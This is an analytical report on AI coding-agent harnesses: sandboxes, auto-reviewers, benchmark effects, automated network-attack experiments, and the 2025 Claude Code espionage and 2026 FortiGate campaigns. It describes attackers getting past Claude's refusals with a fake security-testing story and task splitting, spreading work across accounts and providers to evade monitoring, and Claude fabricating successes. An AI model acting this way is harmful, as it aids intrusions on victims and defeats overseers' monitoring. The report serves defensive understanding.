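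Most of the requests may have been harmless, so a 93% approval rate doesn't show that users were careless. Figures from OpenAI support this reading. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether Codex can take an action outside its sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of use within OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. The reviewing agent, which doesn't get tired, approved 713 of those 720 (about 99%) and refused 7. Codex found another way to continue after 4 of the refusals, which left 3 interruptions.

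Users' efforts to avoid approval prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work's overall direction instead of checking each step.

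People's one advantage over a filter is that they can judge the purpose of an action. A filter that checks only whether GitHub is on its list can't detect whether the developer wanted her code there. Filters also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

An automatic reviewer can consider an action's purpose and is not subject to fatigue, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic says its classifier catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, meaning those that go further than the user wanted. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of constructed cases of this kind and 99.3% of constructed prompt-injection attacks involving hostile code, stolen secrets or uploads. The companies used different tests, so these rates are not directly comparable. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead its reviewer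 into approving commands.

An attacker can also trick the user into giving the agent harmful instructions. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, running an authorized internal test, persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included routine setup steps along with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the safeguards that compare an action with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. A limit on reading the credentials file, or a filter that blocked the outside address, would have prevented this regardless of who made the request.

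### Who can switch the limits off

In that test, as in the package example, the user was a victim and would have wanted the limits to work. A malicious user who controls the machine can leave Claude Code's sandbox off, or start Codex with an option that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Sandboxes and filters on a laptop protect the owner from a hijacked or overreaching agent, but do very little to stop the owner from misusing the agent.

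An employer can take some of this control away from the user. OpenAI (2026) describes settings that its own staff can't override. The filter permits expected sites, blocks the text-sharing site `pastebin.com` and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex also logs prompts, approval decisions and blocked requests, which help the security team distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate misuse. But a developer under similar restrictions can still type commands into an ordinary terminal, as Anthropic notes, so an employee could steal files without using the agent.

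Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. Security teams at companies evaluating Claude Cowork found that their software for monitoring employees' computers couldn't track activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

When the provider runs the sandbox, it has a checkpoint that a malicious user can't switch off. A user of Claude Code's cloud version has no command line of his own on the virtual machine, because Claude runs every command. Even if he chooses the "Full" network setting, which permits any site, the traffic passes through a proxy that Anthropic controls. The proxy limits the rate of requests, filters some content and records which sites the machine requests. Anthropic can therefore see the conversation and the destinations, and can block a connection the user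 wants to make. The sandbox may still fail, since agents reached the real internet from AI companies' own test environments in 2026. A malicious user can also avoid the proxy by running the agent on his own machine.

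## How much the harness adds: the same model with different software around it

The sandboxes and filters around coding agents restrict what a model can do, but a harness also lets the model do more. Researchers can measure how much more by giving one model the same task in two different harnesses.

A harness can help a model in four ways. It can give the model access to actions, such as running code or opening a connection. It can make execution reliable by supplying tested code for steps the model often gets wrong. It can provide memory across steps, since the model itself keeps nothing between runs. It can run several copies of the model in parallel on parts of one job. Most harnesses combine some of these, so a higher score alone isn't enough to show which one helped.

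### Puzzle games with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test how well AI systems learn something unfamiliar. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

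The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If a typical person who finished a level took $h$ actions and the model took $a$, the model scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a cap. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 therefore gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level counts as zero. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it is, but every move the model repeats because it forgot the first attempt does.

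In September 2026 the foundation ran OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on its semi-private games in two harnesses. The standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The second, called the Provider Adapter, uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the model's private reasoning, the working text it produces before each reply, which OpenAI doesn't show to customers. The other is compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for each level of reasoning effort:

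| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
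| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. Compared with the standard harness, the adapter added 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort, and it cost less at every level. Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness with the most reasoning.

In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into its notes, which that harness keeps.

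OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Enabling retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

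OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra also showed a gain. The available moves in the game stayed the same in both tests, so the gain came from memory, not from access to more actions. Neither test scored the two features separately.

### Why ARC Prize compares models on the lower score

ARC Prize considers the standard figure comparable across models because each model gets the same minimal interface and must decide for itself what to write down. It believes that an artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter's figure shows how well Astra performs with features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends testing with such features because they match ChatGPT and Codex. The adapter's figure is therefore the better guide to what Astra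 can do in those products, though the standard figure is better for ranking it against other companies' models.

Comparing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol. The other 37 points of the gap came with the change of harness.

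ARC Prize also distrusts custom harnesses because they can contain a person's solution. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set. One harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, and that their scores partly measure the people who designed them.

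ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which includes a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. This harness did give the model access to new actions, which it used to build its own tools for acting reliably. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

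### A layer that carries out the model's plans

An earlier experiment isolated the effect of reliable execution more directly. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could attack a whole company network, moving from one computer to another. They wanted to automate red-team exercises, in which a company has specialists attack its own systems to find weaknesses. They built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 computers, with known security flaws and no defenders. Each attacking system had five attempts per network, of 75 minutes each. It succeeded on a network if any attempt obtained an important set of data or took control of an important computer.

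The main comparison used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in both harnesses. In the simpler one, the model wrote its own commands, guided by a prompt the researchers had prepared with an expert at an AI company. In the other, called Incalmo, the model chose among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or copying out data, and conventional programs turned each choice into working commands. Incalmo also kept a record of the agent's findings for the model to consult.

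| Result with Sonnet 4 | Model writes its own commands | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with at least one successful attempt | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Networks where all five attempts succeeded | 0 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Networks where it obtained every important asset | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

A model with a command line can already run any command, so access to actions can't explain this gap. The model struggled to use the command line well. In logs from a smaller set of networks, Singer and colleagues judged 47–90% of the tasks irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and network. Many of the relevant tasks failed because the commands were wrong. Long outputs also filled the transcript, and one command returned more than 30,000 characters of file locations.

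The researchers then removed parts of Incalmo and tested ten models on ten of the networks. When the models had to combine 19 smaller ready-made actions instead of choosing among the five broad tasks, none succeeded on any network. When the models kept the broad tasks but couldn't consult the stored records, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Reliable execution of whole tasks therefore mattered more in this experiment than access to stored records.

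Incalmo also contains a good deal of human expertise, including ready-made attacks on known flaws, so the comparison measures the effect of added specialist skill as well as of a better connection between the model and its tools. Singer and colleagues built both Incalmo and the networks, so it may suit these networks unusually well. But its success still depended on a model's planning. Caldera, a conventional attack tool with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, made no progress on the ten networks.

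An attacker using a layer like Incalmo could connect it to another provider's model if one provider closed his account. With Incalmo, all ten models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. Smaller models with the layer did better than larger ones without it. Providers still had some control, since OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks and kept the researchers from testing its reasoning models and GPT-5.

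These are results for models from 2025 and earlier, and they don't establish how much help a 2026 model would need.

### Newer models on a simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since reported much better results from newer models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", as about 20 computers in four separate parts. Getting from first exploration to complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

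In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

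AISI reports the token limits and numbers of attempts for these results but not whether every model used the same harness, so the gains can't be treated as a clean comparison of models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 at least had the same number of attempts and the same 100-million-token limit. Some older models had fewer attempts at that limit, and two never had more than 10 million tokens.

AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks give better evidence of how much the model contributes. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the company Irregular gave older and newer models much larger budgets than usual. AISI added a compaction tool so that the models could keep track of long attempts. Among models with the same type of harness, the newer ones gained more from the extra budget. AISI concludes that the ability to use a long attempt depends on the model, but it can't say exactly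 how much the model and the harness each contribute. Probably the tool preserves the record of the attempt and the newer models make better use of it.

The token budget alone also changes results. Models solved about 8% of these shorter tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI deliberately used a low limit and a simple harness in its tests of how quickly cyber capability is advancing, and it acknowledges that both choices lead it to underestimate what the models can do. A failure in such a test may therefore be due more to the set-up than to the model.

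The same uncertainty applies to open-weight models, which an attacker can run in any harness. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by July 2026, got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. AISI can't tell from GLM-5.2's progress alone whether it stalled because it lacked a particular cyber skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. A harness like Incalmo could help with the first problem by supplying ready-made attacks, and with the second by keeping records for the model to consult.

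Neither AISI's simulations nor Singer and colleagues' networks had active defenders. AISI also didn't penalize models for setting off security alerts. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may have come from unintended shortcuts.

### Whether better models need less from a harness

One view is that elaborate harnesses are temporary, because their best general ideas end up inside the models or the providers' own services and the rest become unnecessary. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks the model to reason step by step. This began as an outside technique for GPT-3, and OpenAI later developed it into o1, a model that reasons by default. If so, scores in a minimal harness should rise quickly, and an elaborate harness should add less with each new model.

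The opposing view is that the harness still determines much of what a model can do. If so, even the newest models should gain a lot from a better harness, and a weaker model in a good harness should sometimes beat a stronger one in a poor harness. Singer and colleagues take this view because the layer mattered more than model size in their experiment. OpenAI makes the related point that evaluations rarely measure a model in isolation.

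The first prediction of the "temporary" view has held up well. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best official score was 0.5%, and by September Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard harness. The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. Memory features added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra at its maximum effort, so the gain in points did not shrink. The relative gain did shrink, since Sol's score almost tripled while Astra's rose by a little over half. But OpenAI tested Sol on the easier public games, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.

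Much of the disagreement comes from treating all harnesses as the same. Of the parts of a harness, the strategies humans write for a particular task seem the most likely to become less important. Astra can write its own game-solving programs, and Mythos Preview can complete long attacks that earlier models could not.

Memory matters even for the strongest models, but it doesn't require an elaborate harness. The features that helped Sol and Astra are ordinary settings in OpenAI's service, and OpenAI trains its models to work with them. Developers can get these features only through that service, so OpenAI controls the features. Even more capable models will still need software to connect them to anything they act on.

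None of these comparisons tests parallel work by several agents. A fair test would give one agent and a team of agents the same model, tools and total token budget. Parallel work matters for misuse because the harness in the 2025 espionage campaign divided work among several agents. Anthropic has also found that orchestration, the use of software to coordinate many model runs, is a sign of a high-risk actor.

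Repeating Singer and colleagues' experiment with a 2026 model would help to settle the dispute over execution. If elaborate harnesses are losing importance, a model that writes its own commands should now succeed on most of the 40 networks, and Incalmo should add little. AISI's results make that plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison that changes only the harness.

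## The 2025 espionage campaign that ran on Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers who were using Claude Code to break into organizations' computers and steal information. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) is the main account of the campaign. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, which had no active defenders, many of the targeted organizations presumably had people and software watching for intruders.

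### How the attackers divided the work

Claude Code is already a harness, and the attackers built a second layer of software around it so they could run many copies of Claude at once. Anthropic calls this second layer the attackers' framework.

| Part of the operation | What it did |
|---|---|
| Human operators | Chose the targets and approved each escalation |
| The framework | Recorded the state of each attack, moved it from stage to stage, gave tasks to copies of Claude and collected the results |
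| Claude | Chose the actions within a task, wrote the tool calls and interpreted the results |
| MCP servers | Passed Claude's tool calls to security-testing software and returned the output |

The operators decided whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting one, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take. In a post summarizing the report, Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the final approval.

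The attackers set up MCP servers to run commands on dedicated testing machines, control a browser, analyse code, check suspected weaknesses, and receive confirmation that an exploit had worked. Most of the software behind these servers was open source, and security testers use the same programs. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, adds that Claude Code ran on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with many security-testing programs.

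The attackers spent their programming effort on connecting these tools rather than inventing new ones. The result gave Claude all four kinds of help that a harness can provide: access to actions, reliable execution, memory and parallel work. Claude kept text files that listed the systems it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack. An operator could use these notes to resume an attack after an interruption or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

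### What the 80–90% estimate counts

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work, based on the speed of the activity and the number and pattern of requests. Anthropic also noticed that Claude read far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

The report gives no count of tasks or hours behind the estimate, and Anthropic has described the figure as a share of three different things. In the report it is a share of tactical work, and in the summary it is a share of the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in sworn testimony in December 2025 that it was a share of the work that previously required humans (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The attackers also had to build the framework,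 set up many accounts and run a network that hid their location. A count of tactical work probably leaves most of that out, so the summary's version looks too strong.

Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. He cited the 80–90% figure in support of this, so the two estimates are not independent, although they are close (ten out of eleven is 91%).

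At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's summary originally gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected a day later. The wrong figure still appears in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, in which Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, writes about the hearing. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, but copies of Claude working in parallel could easily reach it. Thirty copies that each made one request every ten seconds would make three per second.

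This tempo shows that nobody typed each request by hand. Anthropic argues that it also proves the attackers used an autonomous model, but the framework's ordinary code could have produced many of the requests from templates, so the tempo doesn't show how many of the decisions were Claude's.

The operators kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and took Chinese national holidays off. Anthropic cites this schedule as evidence of who they were. It also suggests that people stayed involved throughout, although Claude may have kept working while they were away. The House Committee on Homeland Security's invitation to testify, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". This description is fair, since Claude did long stretches of the work and people approved each escalation.

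### Claude's false claims of success

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check its results before relying on them. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it gives no error rate.

Software can catch some of these errors. It can test a password by trying to log in, and one of the attackers' MCP servers was built to check whether an exploit had worked. Checking whether a document is secret or valuable is harder to automate, because that depends on what is already public and what the attackers want to know.

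The report's examples leave some doubt about how much the operators checked Claude's work. Anthropic writes that all of Claude's claimed results needed careful validation, but ten minutes is little time to check several hours of work. The operators may have done more checking at other times, which would lower Claude's share of the total effort, or they may have accepted some results without checking them.

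### Why each task looked harmless

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators had to hide what they were doing. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. They also gave it small technical tasks without the context that would have revealed their purpose.

Security testers routinely look for weaknesses in a system or check which accounts a password opens, but doing so is a crime if the system's owner hasn't agreed to it. Claude could not verify from a prompt that the owner had agreed, and a copy of Claude that saw only one task had little reason to doubt the cover story.

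The report is unclear about whether Claude or the framework split up the attacks. In one passage, Claude divides them into tasks for other copies of Claude. In the next, the framework's own code manages the stages while Claude carries out specific actions. If a copy of Claude did the planning, it must have seen much more of the attack than the others did and still been fooled by the cover story. If the framework did it, perhaps no copy saw the whole plan.

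Splitting the work also made Anthropic's monitoring harder. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers used many accounts, each with separate copies of the model working on parts of attacks against different targets. Someone reviewing one account might therefore have seen only what looked like part of an ordinary security test. The attackers also hid where their traffic came from by sending it through a network they controlled.

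The pattern across tasks and accounts was the evidence of misuse. A security company might test one client's systems, but it would rarely test government agencies and chemical manufacturers in several countries at once. It would have even less reason to sort a client's private data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic hasn't explained exactly how it linked the accounts. The operator of an open MCP server also has difficulty linking anonymous searches.

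At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request for help in finding weaknesses should raise an immediate flag. That rule would catch attackers like these, but also the many defenders who make the same request every day. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has since begun to check the person as well as the request, by sending riskier work of this kind through a verification programme for security professionals. They also say it is developing ways to detect long autonomous sequences and the use of attack tools through MCP. Because these signals show how someone uses the model over time, splitting a job into innocent-looking tasks should do less to hide it.

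### How Anthropic found the campaign, and what it could see

Anthropic uses several automated systems to detect suspicious use, including classifiers and rules that match known patterns. Graham testified that one of them triggered a human investigation, but did not say which one. The November report attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack, so the pattern of activity may have triggered it.

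The alert came within two weeks of the first offensive activity Anthropic could confirm. Investigators then took ten days to map the campaign, using Claude to analyse the large amount of data. They banned accounts as they identified them, so some may have stayed active for about three weeks after the attacks began. Anthropic also notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

As with other tools that customers run themselves, Anthropic could read the prompts, tool calls and returned results, but could not observe the attackers' machines or anything they did without Claude. It also acknowledges that it can see only the use of its own models, so it could not rule out that the attackers used others.

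Claude's false claims complicated the investigation too. A report from Claude of a stolen password didn't prove the theft, so investigators had to compare its claims with the tool results or with information from the target. Anthropic says its investigation validated a handful of intrusions, but it doesn't explain how.

The targets saw a different part of the campaign. Lee argues that their security teams could not see the opening stages because those took place inside Anthropic's systems. This is true of some of the work, such as researching a weakness and writing code to exploit it, but a scan has to reach the target's computers and could have left traces in their logs. Those traces would have pointed to the attackers' machines or the network that hid them, and would not necessarily have revealed that a model was choosing the actions.

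### What critics doubted, and what has appeared since

Many security researchers doubted the November report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called it "made up" and others thought Anthropic had overstated the incident.

The most practical complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the digital fingerprints of their files. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organizations use these indicators to find out whether the same group has attacked them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts the report with one that the security company Volexity released a month earlier. Volexity also concluded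 that a group with suspected links to China was using language models, but it published indicators.

Graham partly answered this complaint when he testified that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI companies. Sharing them may have helped those partners, but it didn't help a hospital or a small manufacturer that wanted to search its own logs, and it gave outside researchers nothing to verify.

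Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in how people see this campaign, because a report that its model can do the work of skilled hackers also advertises the model. Anthropic also used the report to urge defenders to adopt AI. But it disclosed in the same report that attackers fooled Claude and that the company took up to two weeks to notice. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want the evidence behind the 80–90% estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

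Others doubted that Claude could have done so much. Dan Tentler, a security specialist quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. But the 90% estimate measures Claude's share of the tactical work, not how often it succeeded. Claude could have done that much and still failed often, and Anthropic reports that most of the attempted break-ins did fail. The attackers' framework may also explain part of the difference between their results and other users', since the experiment by Singer and colleagues showed how much a better harness can improve the same model's results, at least on networks without defenders.

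Ars Technica also asks what the automation was worth if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people would have done better. Nobody can answer this from the published figures, because they include no comparison with a human team attacking the same targets. A low success rate could still be worthwhile for an attacker if each attempt takes only a few minutes of a person's time. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Graham agreed that the techniques weren't fundamentally new, and described the campaign's advantage as speed and scale.

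The campaign now has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that security teams use as a common vocabulary. The entry describes the group as a likely Chinese espionage actor and lists more than 20 techniques. This makes the campaign easier to compare with others, but it does little to confirm Anthropic's report, because every technique cites the same reference and the descriptions closely follow that report.

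In Anthropic's June 2026 analysis, Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in the campaign. Dozens of medium-risk users among the 832 banned accounts they studied each used a similar number, so the count alone would not have singled the group out. They gave it the maximum risk score of 100 mainly because its harness let Claude link many stages of an attack and act on its own decisions. This supports the view that the framework mattered more than any one tool, but Anthropic designed the scoring method and chose the data, so the analysis is not outside validation either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated has since adopted this way of operating, but it is not outside validation for the same reason.

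The campaign probably happened, given the sworn testimony and the detail Anthropic has added over time. The exact share of the work that Claude did is much less certain.

### Which checkpoint stopped the attackers

The attackers controlled three of the six checkpoints between the model and its targets.

| Checkpoint | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | Anthropic, through training | The cover story and the small tasks got past it |
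| The provider's monitoring | Anthropic | It detected the campaign within two weeks and led to the bans |
| The harness | The attackers | They built the framework and ran Claude Code on their own machine |
| The gateway or tool server | The attackers | They set up the MCP servers |
| The network filter | The attackers | They controlled the machine's connections and hid where their traffic came from |
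| The target | The organizations under attack | Most break-ins failed, for reasons Anthropic hasn't explained |

The provider's monitoring is the only checkpoint that clearly worked, but it detected the campaign only after the attackers had entered a handful of organizations. The targets' defences may have stopped many of the other attempts, but Claude's mistakes could also explain some of the failures.

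The attackers' harness had a person approve sensitive actions, but this didn't protect the targets because that person was one of the attackers. The approval step helped them catch Claude's errors and control the operation.

Anthropic could monitor the attackers because they used a model that ran on its computers. Graham argued before the House Committee on Homeland Security that they had to, because American limits on chip exports had held back Chinese models. Anthropic supports those limits, and he offered no direct evidence of why the group chose Claude. Using Claude put all of its tool calls in one company's records, where investigators could connect the accounts. If the attackers had spread the same tasks across several providers, each company would have seen less of the pattern.

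## The 2026 firewall campaign that used several models at once

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries with the help of language models from at least two providers. A firewall controls traffic between an organization's network and the internet, and Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls often also give staff remote access to the network. Investigators could reconstruct the campaign mainly because the attacker had left working files on a publicly accessible server, whereas Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign through its own monitoring.

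### What Amazon found

The main account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) covered it on 20 February, two days after the last activity Amazon recorded. AWS describes the attacker as Russian-speaking, probably motivated by money, and either one person or a small group. It rates their technical skill as low to medium and knows of no link to a state.

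The break-ins needed little skill. Ordinary scanning software searched the internet for firewalls whose administration page was open to outsiders, then tried common passwords. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls. A firewall's settings file contains recoverable passwords and a description of the network behind it, so each file could help the attacker get further into that network. At several organizations, the attacker copied the complete database of account credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, possibly to prepare for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

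The attacker used one provider's model to write tools, plan attacks and help with daily work, and turned to a second provider's model when they were stuck inside a network. In one case they gave a model a full map of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to break into more of its systems. AWS doesn't name either provider or mention MCP or ARXON in its report.

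### The exposed server and ARXON

The description of ARXON, the attacker's custom MCP server, comes from a separate analysis of the exposed files. Aviatrix, a security vendor, lists the original analysis as a 21 February post on the blog Cyber and Ramen. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* credits it to an independent Japanese researcher in one passage and to the security company Hunt.io in another. The article says only that the files appear to come from the campaign Amazon described, but the two accounts match closely. Both describe a program that connects to victims' networks and scans them with the same two open-source tools.

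CyberInsider and Williams (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, describe three stages:

1. A conventional program called CHECKER2 used stolen firewall settings to connect to many networks in parallel and record what it found.
2. ARXON passed these records to Claude and to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
3. The models returned assessments of weaknesses, lists of priorities and step-by-step plans.

According to Williams, ARXON queried the models itself, which is unusual for an MCP server. The search server in the York example had no contact with the model. The providers may therefore have received ARXON's requests as ordinary questions, with no tool call in them. A detection system that looks for attack tools connected through MCP could miss such requests.

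One deployment of CHECKER2 processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries. This count doesn't show how many targets were broken into, so it doesn't replace Amazon's figure of more than 600 compromised firewalls. However, CyberInsider also says each run started from a firewall's settings file, which suggests the attacker may have held settings from more firewalls than Amazon counted.

### Whether the models acted or only advised

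Most of the published evidence shows models giving advice and writing code. Once the programs existed, the scanning and password guessing could run without a model. Nick Harris, a security chief whom Williams interviewed, calls the attack "standard automation via custom tooling" rather than AI-generated. This fairly describes how the attacker got in, but the models still contributed a great deal. AWS says the amount of custom software would normally point to a well-resourced development team.

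The main evidence that a model may have acted directly is a settings file for Claude Code. CyberInsider reports that the file included credentials for a victim's network and pre-approved several attack programs, so Claude Code could have run them without asking the attacker each time. The server also held folders named after Claude, with cached prompts and task results, so the attacker had clearly used Claude for something. But the pre-approval doesn't prove that Claude ever ran the programs. Neither CyberInsider nor Williams counts Claude's actions, and nothing in their accounts supports an estimate like Anthropic's 80–90% for the espionage campaign.

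The attacker's failures suggest that a person carried out at least some of the plans. AWS found that the models' commands were technically accurate, but that the attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan and couldn't work out why an attempt had failed.

A later case gives clearer evidence of a model choosing and carrying out its own actions. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek's model in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. For a session on 7 May, the researchers recovered the attacker's initial instruction and no further input. The model looked for systems with a known flaw, tried to exploit it and failed. It then chose a more widely used product and found 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable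 versions, but couldn't break into any of them.

Unit 42 confirmed that the same attacker, working by hand, extracted data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The model had picked its own targets and changed its approach, but none of the confirmed break-ins came from it.

### What each provider could see

When an attacker splits work between providers, each provider has only part of the evidence. The table shows what each party to the firewall campaign could have observed, based on the roles AWS describes.

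| Party | What it could observe | What it could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| The main provider | Requests for code, plans and daily help | The scans, the break-ins and the other provider's answers |
| The second provider | Questions about how to get further into particular networks | How the attacker got in, and the tools built with the first model |
| A victim | Logins and activity on its own network | The other victims and both models |

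Some of these fragments would have looked harmless, since a network engineer might well ask for a program that reads firewall settings. But the network map with working passwords was suspicious by itself, even though a security tester might have sent one with a client's permission. No published account reveals whether either provider noticed.

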